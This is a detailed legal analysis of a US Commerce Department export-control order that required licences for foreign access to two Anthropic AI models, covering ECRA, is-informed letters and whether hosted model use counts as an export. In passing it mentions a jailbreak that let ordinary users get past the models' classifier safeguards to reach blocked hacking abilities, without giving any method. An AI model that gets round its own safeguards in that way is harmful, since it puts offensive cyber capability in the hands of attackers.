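A proposal from April 2023 also suggests that BIS can identify a technology before it receives at least some of the comments. BIS (2023) wrote that it had identified certain automated peptide synthesizers, machines that assemble short chains of amino acids, as a section 1758 technology. It then asked for comments on its proposed controls. But the docket number dates from 2022, so BIS may have consulted the public earlier.

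In these cases BIS described a kind of substance or machine and published the control or proposal, whereas the June order named two products of one company. Even on the middle reading, officials would have to explain whether the technology they had identified was large language models in general, models with a certain level of hacking ability, or only the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the letter also did not specify what controlled items the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The statute's definition of technology depends on such a connection.

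Supporters of the order can point to Commerce's use of is-informed letters, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes as frequent precursors to wider public restrictions. Commerce has regularly sent them to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But according to Just Security, those letters concerned customers that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. They show that Commerce can write to one company before it makes a general rule, but not that it can skip identification when it relies on section 4817.

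Rozenshtein had the same general practice in mind when he called the legal framework for the order "facially plausible". He noted that is-informed letters avoid the delay of notice and comment. He wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and did not discuss section 4817.

### The questions from Congress and Kessler's answer

On June 18, four members of the House asked Lutnick about the missing steps. They were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California and Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

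Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained 12 questions. The members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process "before identifying those models as an emerging technology" and, if not, on what basis it claimed authority to bypass it. They also asked Lutnick to name every legal authority he was relying on and to explain whether Commerce would use notice and comment if it extended the control to other developers.

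The notice requirement is in section 4817(a)(2)(C). The members instead cited section 4817(b)(2)(B), which is about countries, end uses and end users. The error does not weaken their question, since the requirement applies to the process they described.

They asked for a response by June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is Kessler's July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

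Kessler was comparing letters with licence applications, and he may well be right about letters that rest only on the EAR's end-use rules. But section 4817(a) governs an earlier decision about which technologies Commerce can control under that section. Congress required several departments to take part in that decision. S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no answer from Kessler on this point.

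His statement is also hard to reconcile with subsection (b)(2)(A), under which the Secretary is to set the level of control, including any licence requirement, "in coordination with" the Secretaries of Defense and State and the heads of other agencies, "as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" may give Commerce some flexibility, but they are a weak basis for excluding the other departments altogether.

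On June 12, officials from outside Commerce helped decide what to do. Treasury Secretary Bessent met senior White House officials that morning, and the administration consulted the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Commerce could argue that this was interagency work in substance, but a few hours of emergency meetings are not obviously the "regular, ongoing" process that the statute describes, and Kessler did not describe them that way.

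Another possibility is that the agencies had confidentially identified some class of AI models before June. Subsection (a) does not expressly require them to publish a final decision. But Commerce must report every 180 days to CFIUS and several congressional committees on what it has done under section 4817, so members of those committees could check whether this happened.

Committee members from both parties were unhappy with how BIS had been working. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, but he did not think more regulation "equates to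 more national security".

### How strict can the control be?

Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce must decide which exports need a licence. Under the U.S. Code, it must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, unless an exception applies. Akin Gump lists China, Russia and Iran among those countries.

The statute sets no maximum level of control, so it does not rule out a worldwide licence requirement. But the Secretary must take into account the lists of countries to which the United States restricts exports, and the technology's potential end uses and end users. An order that applies the same control to a hospital in Canada and a military laboratory in China therefore needs some explanation.

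One possible reason for a broader control is that a control limited to China and Russia might be easy to evade. People can reach a hosted model from almost anywhere, and a Chinese intelligence agency could open an account through a company in a third country. Lutnick's letter, as journalists and lawyers have described it, did not include this argument. Two weeks later he exempted the trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 requirement. By then Commerce could evidently distinguish between users, although it had also had two weeks of talks with Anthropic about safeguards.

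If Anthropic had applied for a licence, other departments would have had a role, because subsection (b)(3) applies the ordinary interagency procedures to these applications. The subsection also requires Commerce to consider information from the Director of National Intelligence about any threat the proposed export would pose.

Commerce may not use Section 4817 to control certain informational materials, a limit that Anthropic's customer has raised in its lawsuit. Commerce can choose whether to apply other exceptions. The most relevant of these covers the sale or licensing of a "finished item" and associated technology, if the American seller generally makes both available to its customers. Akin Gump explains that Congress was mainly concerned with technology that would help foreign countries make important items themselves, and less with finished products.

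Fable 5 might fit this description, because Anthropic offered it to the general public. Mythos 5 is a harder case, because Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations. Whether giving customers hosted access amounts to selling or licensing an item is also unclear. Even if the exception applied, it would not have made the June order unlawful. It provides that Commerce "shall not be required" to impose a licence requirement on such sales, which leaves Commerce free to impose one. The exception mainly relieves Commerce of the duty to require licences for ordinary sales to embargoed countries.

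### A hypothetical model

Suppose a company in Oregon has trained a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. On March 1 it tells Commerce that it will begin selling hosted access on May 1.

Commerce first has to decide what it wants to control and whether that is technology subject to the EAR. The model's weights are the best candidate. If the company had already posted them for anyone to download, the exclusion for published information would probably exempt them from the EAR.

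The agencies then test the model and find that, without expert help, it can shut down a simulated power station. This is evidence that the model matters to national security, but the agencies still have to decide whether it is essential. They also check whether an existing entry on the control list covers the weights. If one does, Commerce may have to use that entry instead of section 4817.

Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the test results, intelligence about foreign interest in the model, any relevant CFIUS files and the advice of outside experts. They learn that a foreign laboratory is about a year behind. A control would therefore help for only a limited time, and it might discourage similar research in the United States. After weighing this, they decide on March 20 that the technology qualifies. They define it by what a model can do in a specified test, so that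 the definition also covers other companies' models.

BIS publishes the proposed definition on March 21 and accepts comments for 30 days. It considers them and sends the company an is-informed letter on April 28, three days before the release. The letter would satisfy the timing requirement on all three readings. The schedule works only because the company gave two months' warning. The June executive order limits early access to 30 days, so a 30-day comment period would leave no time for testing.

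The letter requires a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, and to military and intelligence users elsewhere. After consulting Defense and State, Commerce exempts electricity companies in allied countries that want to test their own defences. The State Department must then propose that the relevant international groups control the technology. If a group has not done so after three years, the government can decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control.

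Now suppose the company gives no warning, and a researcher discovers the model's abilities two days after release. On the identification-first reading, Commerce cannot use section 4817 until it has published a notice and considered the comments. In the meantime, it must find another legal power or persuade the company to withdraw the model. On the middle reading, the departments can meet and identify the technology that night, and Commerce can send the letter in the morning and invite comments later. The urgency reading is the only one that lets Commerce send the letter before the other departments have identified the technology. Even then, Commerce would have to explain why coordinating the licence requirement with Defense and State was not "appropriate".

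## When can a licence be required by letter to one company?

Lutnick's letter of June 12 also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR. BIS can use this provision without first identifying an emerging technology if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or a few other countries. But the June order required a licence for every foreign person in the world.

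### How an is-informed letter works

Many sections of part 744 contain two prohibitions. One applies when an exporter knows that an item is going to a prohibited use or user. The other applies when BIS tells an exporter that it needs a licence because of a risk, whether or not the exporter knew of the risk. The sections on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work this way, as do those on military users and supercomputers. The second prohibition lets officials use intelligence about a customer to stop a sale without revealing that intelligence to the exporter.

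BIS can send a letter without first publishing a new rule, because the regulation that authorises the letter is already public. The letter applies that regulation to particular exports by one company. Under section 744.22(b), BIS can notify a person individually, amend the EAR, or publish a separate notice in the Federal Register. ECRA also exempts BIS's export control work from the general federal rulemaking procedure, which usually includes public comment. The separate comment requirement in section 4817 applies only to emerging and foundational technologies.

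A letter binds only the company that receives it. If two companies sell the same product and BIS writes to one of them, the other can keep exporting and may never learn of the letter. Section 744.22 sets no expiry date for a requirement imposed by letter and does not oblige BIS to review it.

### Earlier letters about chips and software

BIS has used these letters several times to restrict China's access to hardware and software used for AI. On August 26, 2022, the government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips, which developers use to train AI models, to China and Russia. Nvidia told investors that the government was concerned the chips might be put to military use or diverted to military users there. Six weeks later BIS published general rules on advanced chips for China.

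Nvidia then designed a less powerful chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 too. The requirement covered China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The next month, BIS sent letters requiring licences for sales to China to companies that make chip-design software, including Cadence and Synopsys. It withdrew those requirements in early July during a trade truce.

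The Nvidia letters covered whole countries, although Just Security describes the China letters as covering specific customers. An ordinary Chinese internet company needed a licence for A100 chips even though the government's stated concern was the military. This helps Commerce, because BIS had already treated every customer in a country as a possible route to a prohibited user. But BIS feared the product would be misused in each of those countries, whereas the June order also covered people in countries where BIS had no such concern.

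### What does section 744.22 say?

BIS (2021) created section 744.22 in an interim final rule that took effect on March 16, 2021. In ECRA, Congress had directed the President to control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services. BIS concluded that these controls would have little effect without matching controls on exports to the same organisations. Section 744.21 already restricted exports to military users in China, Russia and Venezuela, but its general prohibition covered only certain listed items, whereas section 744.22 covers every item subject to the EAR.

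Paragraph (a) of BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" that an item is intended for a military-intelligence end use or end user in one of the countries covered. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that this is the case, and an exporter cannot escape the rule by deliberately avoiding the facts. But a general suspicion that some unknown customer might be a spy would not normally be enough.

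Under paragraph (b), which Lutnick cited, BIS may require a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)" when it sees an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" one of the same end uses or end users, regardless of what the exporter knows. BIS does not have to show that diversion has happened or is likely.

Both paragraphs cover Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as two groups of countries that the United States embargoes or accuses of supporting terrorism. The section's list of intelligence bodies includes agencies in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Besides the two groups, the original rule covered only China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS later amended it to add Belarus, Burma and Cambodia.

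A **military-intelligence end user** is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. The listed organisations include Russia's Main Intelligence Directorate (GRU) and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS can treat unlisted military intelligence bodies in the same way if they belong to the countries covered, but the list is exhaustive for all other countries. Its entry for "other countries" names no organisation and only refers back to the Venezuelan entry. This looks like a drafting error.

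A **military-intelligence end use** means developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing certain weapons and military equipment that support a military-intelligence organisation, or incorporating an item into that equipment. Using Fable 5 to look for flaws in a bank's software would not obviously qualify. Harvard Law Review noted that Lutnick named no such end use, but paragraph (b) also covers a risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence end user, whatever that user does with it.

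These definitions exclude civilian intelligence agencies. In a letter to Lutnick on August 25, six members of Congress from both parties called military-intelligence users a "narrow subset" of the organisations that concern them (Office of Sen. Wyden, 2026). They noted that ECRA as first passed did not let BIS regulate Americans' support for civilian agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security, a gap that Congress closed in 2022. Other government intelligence organisations come under section 744.21, which the June order did not cite. Section 744.22 was therefore the wrong provision if officials were worried about hackers working for the ministry.

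In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS proposed revising the military-intelligence controls and adding new controls on a wider group of users. The August letter urged Commerce to finish this work, so the proposal was not yet in force when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. According to BIS's website, section 744.22 was last updated in February 2025.

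### Why a licence would have been hard to get

Under paragraph (e), BIS reviews every application under section 744.22 "with a presumption of denial". That makes sense for a sale to the GRU, but paragraph (e) also applies to any requirement BIS imposes by letter. On a literal reading, Anthropic would have faced the same presumption if it had asked to serve a hospital in Norway or to let one of its own British engineers work on Fable 5.

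Under paragraph (d), applicants should include all known information about the military-intelligence end use or end user. Anthropic would have had nothing to report about the Norwegian hospital. BIS could still have approved the application, since a presumption of denial is not a ban. But the procedure is meant for applicants who want to deal with a military intelligence service, and almost no one affected by the June order did.

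The only licence exception in the section is for certain US government transactions.

### Can a risk in a few countries justify a worldwide requirement?

The order is not unlawful merely because its scope does not match the list of countries in section 744.22. Paragraph (b) requires BIS to fear that an item will end up in a listed country, but it does not limit where the exporter is sending the item. Suppose a distributor in Dubai has resold American radios to the GRU. BIS could require a licence for further sales to that distributor, even though the section does not name the United Arab Emirates. If BIS could restrict only direct shipments to Russia, the word "diversion" would add very little.

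The best defence of the June order extends this reasoning to a service on the internet. An intelligence officer in Beijing can get access to a hosted model without a distributor by opening an account through a company in Singapore, hiding his location, or using someone else's password. According to Nolan, Anthropic prohibits access to its products from within China, which makes these indirect routes more important. On this argument, if the company cannot tell which foreign users are fronts, any of them could be one, and a requirement limited to China would miss the people it was meant to stop.

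Time also matters because "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", as Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Hoefer adds that a government may reasonably act before it is certain. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the government's case similarly, describing a frontier model as exactly the kind of dual-use capability that export controls exist to govern. On this view, a broad order for a few weeks is better than a precise one that arrives after a foreign military has used the model to break into American systems.

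The main objection is that this would turn a targeted power into a general one. People can sign up for almost any online service from anywhere and resell almost any consumer product. If that were enough to justify a letter, BIS could require a worldwide licence for a laptop or a translation app, and the list of countries in section 744.22 would no longer limit its power. And if BIS could cover the whole world by letter, it would have had little reason to add Belarus, Burma and Cambodia by regulation.

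A defender could reply that the risk must also be "unacceptable". The GRU is likely to get a translation app, but the harm would be small, while even a modest chance that it will get a powerful hacking tool could be too much. This limit is reasonable, but it would depend on how dangerous the item is rather than on the country. It also leaves BIS to decide how much risk is unacceptable, and the section gives no criteria.

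The word "specific" is another obstacle. Paragraph (b) requires both the items and the exports to be specific. The order named two models, which Commerce could say made the exports specific, but it covered every export of those models to anyone. In the chip letters, BIS had named both the products and the destinations.

The defence also depends on Anthropic not knowing who its users are, so it doesn't explain why the order covered Anthropic's own employees. It assumes a service open to anyone, which fits Fable 5 much better than Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Commerce might answer that Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so a leak from even one approved organisation would do more damage. That is a reason to check those organisations carefully, and perhaps to require a licence until the checks were complete.

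The order also left out some risky users. An American in Ohio could use both models without a licence, yet he might sell his password to a foreign intelligence service, so citizenship is only a rough guide to who might pass on access. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, needed because Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. But inadequate safeguards would make the model more dangerous in anyone's hands, so they do not explain why the order applied only to foreigners.

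Mayer Brown accepts that BIS had some factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence, but does not accept that the concern ever justified a requirement this broad. Judging by the text alone, BIS could probably have restricted accounts in third countries where it had reason to suspect diversion. Extending the restriction to every foreigner makes the word "specific" in "specific exports" almost meaningless.

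### A user in Canada

Suppose Claire, a Canadian citizen, works for a legal software company in Toronto and uses Fable 5 to summarise contracts. Her situation is realistic because Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, has employees in Canada. Assume for now that her access counts as an export.

Paragraph (a) does not require Anthropic to get a licence. Claire is not in a country that section 744.22 covers, does not work for military intelligence, and has given Anthropic no reason to think she will share her access with anyone who does.

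Although the June order required a licence for a contracts analyst, section 744.22 would still require none if she left her job and joined the intelligence branch of the Canadian armed forces. For countries the section does not name, its list of military-intelligence end users is exhaustive, and it includes no Canadian organisation.

Suppose a GRU officer in Toronto opens an account. Anthropic needs a licence if it knows who he is, because the section covers Russian military-intelligence users "wherever located" and the GRU is on the list. If he belonged to a Chinese military unit that was not on the list, the section would cover the unit in China but not an office it ran in Toronto.

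Paragraph (b) is relevant here because Anthropic probably does not know who the GRU officer is. If BIS has intelligence that a particular Toronto company is buying access for the GRU, it can send Anthropic a letter about that company. If BIS knows only that the GRU is using Canadian accounts, it might require a licence for new Canadian customers until Anthropic has checked who they are. Anthropic would then need a licence covering Claire because it could not yet distinguish her from the officer.

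That reason no longer applies once Anthropic has confirmed who she is and who employs her. The June order made no exception for users Anthropic had checked, so she would still have needed a licence, and BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal.

### What did Commerce have to find?

BIS can use paragraph (b) only if it concludes that the item is subject to the EAR and that particular exports create an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in the countries covered. Section 744.22 does not require BIS to explain its conclusion to the exporter or disclose its evidence.

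Lutnick's letter warned of diversion to foreign military intelligence, according to the Reuters story, but published accounts of it mention no supporting facts. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Congress should require written findings and strict time limits for emergency orders of this kind. The law currently requires neither for a letter under section 744.22.

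Mayer Brown thinks public evidence supported the risk finding because of the models' reported offensive capabilities. Those capabilities explain why a foreign military would want the models, but not how it would get them. A finding of diversion also needs some evidence about access, such as suspicious accounts, previous attempts by the same organisation, or weaknesses in how Anthropic checks its customers. The jailbreak is relevant mainly because it could have let anyone with an ordinary Fable 5 account use abilities that Anthropic had tried to block, which made any diversion more serious.

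In their June 18 letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked for the factual basis of the finding and the technical evaluations behind it, and asked who had prepared those evaluations. They offered to discuss the matter in a classified meeting, so secrecy alone would not have prevented Commerce from answering.

On the day of the order, an administration official gave reporters another reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). That is a sensible reason to delay a hacking tool, but it applies to criminals and American hackers as much as to foreign armies. Section 744.22 does not authorise BIS to hold back a product simply because the government needs time to secure its systems.

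Lutnick's later letters returned to the regulation's language. He wrote on June 26 that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" before letting selected organisations use Mythos 5, as Axios reported, and he gave the same reason for withdrawing the order on June 30. This supports the view that Commerce was applying section 744.22 throughout, but in the published text of the letters he did not identify the risks or explain how Commerce had measured them.

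### Could Commerce rely on its general powers?

Section 4813(a) of ECRA gives the Secretary of Commerce 16 powers and duties, some of which sound broad enough to support the June order. The House members asked Lutnick whether he was relying on one of them, paragraph (15). Published accounts of his letter mention only sections 4817(b)(1) and 744.22(b).

In the U.S. Code, paragraph (15) directs the Secretary to "establish and maintain processes to inform persons" that they need a BIS licence "to export". The Secretary may do this by notifying one person or by amending a regulation or order. This clearly authorises is-informed letters, but it is less clear that it allows BIS to send one for any reason.

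Paragraph (15) is about processes, which BIS has created in part 744, with a condition for each kind of letter. If the paragraph let BIS ignore those conditions, it would be hard to see why BIS wrote them. The paragraph also mentions only exports, while the June order covered reexports and in-country transfers too.

Paragraph (5) is more promising for Commerce. Under it, the Secretary must require licences, where appropriate, from anyone who exports or reexports "controlled items" or transfers them within a foreign country. ECRA defines "controlled" as "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" under this part of the Act, which includes many products that are not on the control list, even though in everyday use the term means only those that are. Commerce could argue that paragraph (5) lets it require a licence for any of these products, and paragraph (15) lets it do so by letter.

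The difficulty with this argument is that it would let Commerce impose a new worldwide control on any company overnight, without using either section 4817 or the end-use rules. Congress described a more structured system elsewhere in section 4813. Paragraph (2) requires "a list of foreign persons and end-uses" that the government has determined to be a threat, and paragraph (4) requires the Secretary to restrict exports to those on the list.

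Paragraph (16) has the broadest wording. It lets the Secretary "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", so long as it is "not otherwise prohibited by law". BIS relied partly on this paragraph when it created section 744.22, but it did so by publishing a regulation, and it named the countries, explained why it needed the control and asked for comments. That precedent supports using paragraph (16) to write a new end-use rule, but only weakly supports using it to go beyond an existing rule in a private letter.

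Section 4811 also allows the government to use all these powers only to further "all of the objectives" in ECRA's statement of policy. These include a transparent and predictable system and controls tailored to serious threats, but also the flexibility to respond to new threats, so both sides in a dispute could cite them.

Kessler said that is-informed letters need no formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. Section 4813(a) requires Commerce to consult those departments, but his statement does not show whether it did, since a department can give advice without having a veto. The section also does not specify whether Commerce must consult them about each letter or only when it sets up the process.

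A new end-use rule might have suited the government's concerns better than section 744.22 did. ECRA's policy statement says one purpose of export controls is to keep items from people who want to disrupt critical infrastructure. A rule with that purpose would cover criminals and civilian intelligence agencies as well as soldiers. But Part 744 has no section on cyberattacks against infrastructure, so BIS would have had to write one before sending a letter under it.

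## Is using a hosted AI model an export?

Both legal grounds in Lutnick's letter of June 12 let BIS require licences only for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If Anthropic exports nothing when a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, it needed no licence to answer her, even if Commerce was right about the risk.

Commerce evidently regards the use of a hosted model as an export, although the wording of its letter does not settle the matter. As Harvard Law Review quotes it, the letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and "release of the model" to a foreign national. Anthropic's customers never receive the models, so on a literal reading the company could have kept the weights on American servers and continued serving everyone. But on June 26 Lutnick exempted trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, "including deemed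 exports and reexports", as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Organisations that only use a hosted model would not need this exemption unless Commerce regarded their use as an export. Mayer Brown also reads the letter as treating remote access as a release.

Commerce could try to control the model's weights, particular answers, or any use of the running model. Its legal case is strongest for the weights and weakest for ordinary use, which is mainly what the order stopped.

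### Are the weights technology?

Under the EAR, software is a collection of programs, and technology is information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or operating an item. Model weights are closer to technology because a computer cannot execute them without a program that reads them. Rozenshtein counts them as technology, and the Harvard Law Review agrees that giving them to a foreign employee is probably a release.

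The regulations list "models" among the forms that technology can take, next to blueprints and formulae, but this does not help Commerce much. Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, so BIS did not choose it with products like Fable 5 in mind. The firm adds that the June order was the first in which Commerce counted a whole model as controlled technology, and not just the model's weights or source code.

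It is harder to identify what the weights would be necessary for, since technology is always information about some other item. Commerce could say they are necessary to operate the software that runs the model, or to develop a new model by modifying the old one. It could also name a hacking tool that someone might build with the model's help. Lutnick did not choose among these in his letter. The choice matters because information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, according to a note in BIS's rules on the scope of the EAR.

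When an entry on the control list covers technology for the "use" of a product, BIS applies it only to information that serves all six activities in its definition of "use", from operation to refurbishing. But the general definition of technology also lists those activities separately, joined by "or", so information needed only to operate a program can qualify as technology.

### "Necessary" and "required"

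The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of technology in the current EAR uses the word "necessary", as the statute's does. Mayer Brown writes that the EAR use "required" instead, but that is a separate term with a narrower meaning.

In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a rule that rewrote many of the terms in this dispute, BIS rejected four commenters' request to replace "necessary" with "required". It explained that "required" describes certain technology on the control list, and the EAR also cover technology not on the list.

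Required technology is only the portion of the technology "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that puts a product on the list. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With methods A, B and C, a factory can make a version that runs at up to 399 MHz. If it adds methods D and E, it can reach 400 MHz. All five methods are necessary to make the faster version, but only D and E are required technology.

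If BIS listed AI models that could break into a well-defended network without human help, a training method that produced this ability would be required technology. A method for removing duplicate text from training data would be necessary to build such a model, but it would not be required technology because developers use it for every chatbot.

The June order did not rely on a list entry, so Commerce needed to meet only the broader test. Even that test excludes information that is merely helpful.

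### What a control on the weights would reach

A licence requirement for the weights would apply if Anthropic sent a copy to a data centre in Ireland or let a foreign engineer in California inspect the files. However, under section 734.18 of the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption that meets a specified standard protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in certain countries, including China. A company could therefore keep a backup encrypted this way in Ireland without exporting the weights.

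Rozenshtein points out that none of this affects ordinary customers, because they never receive the weights. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them.

It would also have done little about the jailbreak, because someone who bypasses Fable 5's safeguards needs only the answers.

### Can an answer be technology?

Rozenshtein suggests that some answers are themselves technology. Suppose a man in Berlin asks a model how to build a program that will break into a hospital's computers, and the model gives him a working method. The program is an item, and the method is information necessary to develop it, so technology leaves the United States when the provider's server in Virginia sends him the answer.

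The argument also applies inside the United States. Under section 734.15, "oral or written exchanges" with a foreign person can release technology. If the man were a German student in Ohio, the written answer would be the exchange, and Commerce would not have to show that he had received any part of the model. If the answer included the program's source code, Commerce could make the same argument about the code, since the definition of release covers source code as well as technology.

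BIS did not rule out this theory in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concluded that people who use software on a remote server without downloading it receive no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". It did not explain what technology it meant. The most natural reading is that a server can send a user controlled information without sending the software itself.

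An earlier opinion is less helpful to Commerce. BIS (2009) concluded that when customers run programs on a cloud provider's computers and then export the results, the provider is generally not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit from the export. Rozenshtein's theory requires the provider, Anthropic, to be the exporter.

But the 2009 opinion was about a company that rented out computers. Its customers supplied the data, and it could not see what they were running. Anthropic, by contrast, supplies the model that composes the answer, and its classifiers check both the request and the reply. This makes it easier to describe Anthropic as the source of a dangerous answer than to describe the computer rental company as the source of its customers' calculations.

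### The order named models, not answers

Harvard Law Review objects that the theory does not match what Lutnick wrote. He required a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", but did not mention outputs or identify any controlled item that the outputs might help someone make. The order also covered answers the models had not yet written. A customer had at most potential access to those answers, which BIS does not regard as a release.

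Many answers from a hosted model would fall outside the EAR. A contract summary, a recipe or a corrected paragraph is not "necessary" to develop or operate anything in the sense of the EAR. Some answers about hacking would also fall outside the rules, because they repeat published textbooks. That exclusion would not cover a new method of attacking a particular hospital's software.

Under Rozenshtein's theory, Commerce could have required a licence for specified kinds of answer, such as working attack code for industrial control systems. Anthropic could have complied by refusing those requests, which its classifiers were already meant to block. Mayer Brown thinks BIS may have been concerned with offensive outputs like these rather than trying to claim jurisdiction over AI models in general.

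The government could again defend the order as a precaution, since the jailbreak had cast doubt on the classifiers. If Anthropic could not tell which answers were controlled, it could not obey a rule that restricted only those answers. But restricting harmless answers to prevent possible exports does not make those answers exports.

### What counts as a release

Commerce would avoid these difficulties if any use of the model were an export, but the definition of release makes that hard to argue. Apart from oral and written exchanges, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees a text box and a reply, neither of which reveals the weights, the source code or how Anthropic built the model.

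In its 2016 rule, BIS explained that access is not a release if it reveals no technology. A foreign visitor who briefly sees a machine in a factory does not necessarily learn how to make one, so the visit is not necessarily a release. "Theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release either, because nobody has yet revealed the technology. Three commenters wanted BIS to write that an inspection must "actually" or "substantively" reveal something, but BIS thought the text already made this clear.

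In the same rule, BIS changed its draft definition of technology to refer to information "revealed" rather than "gleaned" by looking at something. BIS agreed with a commenter that "revealed" was more objective, because what people glean depends on how clever they are, which nobody can measure.

Commerce might instead rely on the phrase "otherwise transferring" in the deemed-export provision, which covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. BIS kept "otherwise transferring" deliberately, because releases are only one kind of transfer. But the EAR define a transfer as a shipment, transmission or release of an item. A hosted model is neither shipped nor transmitted to its users, so Commerce would still have to show a release.

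When the customer is abroad, Commerce does not need to show a release, because any "actual shipment or transmission" of an item out of the country is an export. But when Anthropic replies to a user in Toronto, only the answer crosses the border. Reddie describes this as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

In 2016, two commenters asked BIS how the EAR treat services. BIS replied that the regulations do not control services "as such", with two exceptions. One forbids servicing an item connected with a violation. The other restricts the help Americans may give with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, and BIS has since extended it to certain work for foreign military intelligence.

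Under the second exception, Anthropic might break the law by knowingly providing a hosted model to a Russian military-intelligence officer, even if it exported nothing to him. The exception would have been a more natural basis for restricting a service than section 744.22, which depends on exports. But it would have been a poor basis for banning every foreign user, because it concerns help with particular activities.

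### BIS's opinions on cloud computing

Companies had relied for years on three letters in which BIS answered questions about cloud services. In the first, from January 2009, BIS decided that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider does export any non-public software or manuals it sends to customers. If it sends none, it does not have to ask about its customers' nationality, whereas the June order forced Anthropic to do so.

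The second letter, dated January 11, 2011, appears in BIS's list of *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". In it, BIS concluded that a cloud company does not make a deemed export when its foreign network administrator can see controlled technology that a customer has stored, because the company is not the exporter of the customer's files.

Clif Burns criticised this reasoning in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011). A person who shows controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States makes a deemed export without exporting anything in the ordinary sense, so the fact that the cloud company is not an ordinary exporter does little to show that it makes no deemed export. Burns also thought the 2009 opinion was hard to reconcile with the usual principle that giving foreigners access to technical data is an export. If he is right, the opinions are less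 reliable than the industry has assumed. But his example was an administrator who could read the controlled files, whereas users of Fable 5 cannot read the weights.

The third letter, from November 2014, is the closest to the facts of the June order. A company asked about an online store where customers use an application "including all its features and functions" without downloading it. BIS replied that no software is exported, because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. The company also asked about government users in certain foreign countries, who would normally need a licence to receive a certain kind of encryption software. BIS found no basis for requiring a licence if the software was on a server in the United States.

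If a foreign government can use controlled encryption software in this way without a licence, a paralegal in Toronto probably should not need one to use Fable 5. The opinion's reasoning would also apply to the weights, even if Commerce replied that the opinion covers software and the weights are technology, because neither leaves the server.

### How much the opinions bind Commerce

The opinions are not regulations, and Commerce can change its position. BIS warned in the 2009 letter that any change in the facts may lead to a different result, and a language model that writes attack code is very different from the rented computers BIS was asked about. Section 734.3(d) of the EAR also bars anyone from relying on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR".

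Still, the 2016 rule, which BIS adopted after public comment, supports the same reading. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions remain on BIS's website and describes the department's approach as consistent until the June order. In a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, export control experts also said that the regulations do not control remote access. Commerce did not respond to Reuters' questions about its authority and has not published a new interpretation.

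In December 2024 BIS adopted a rule on software keys, the codes that let a customer use a program. Under section 734.19(b), keys need the same authorisation as the software "to which they provide access". Anthropic's API customers also receive a key, a string of characters that identifies their account. Commerce could argue that sending an API key to a foreign customer should be treated like sending the model.

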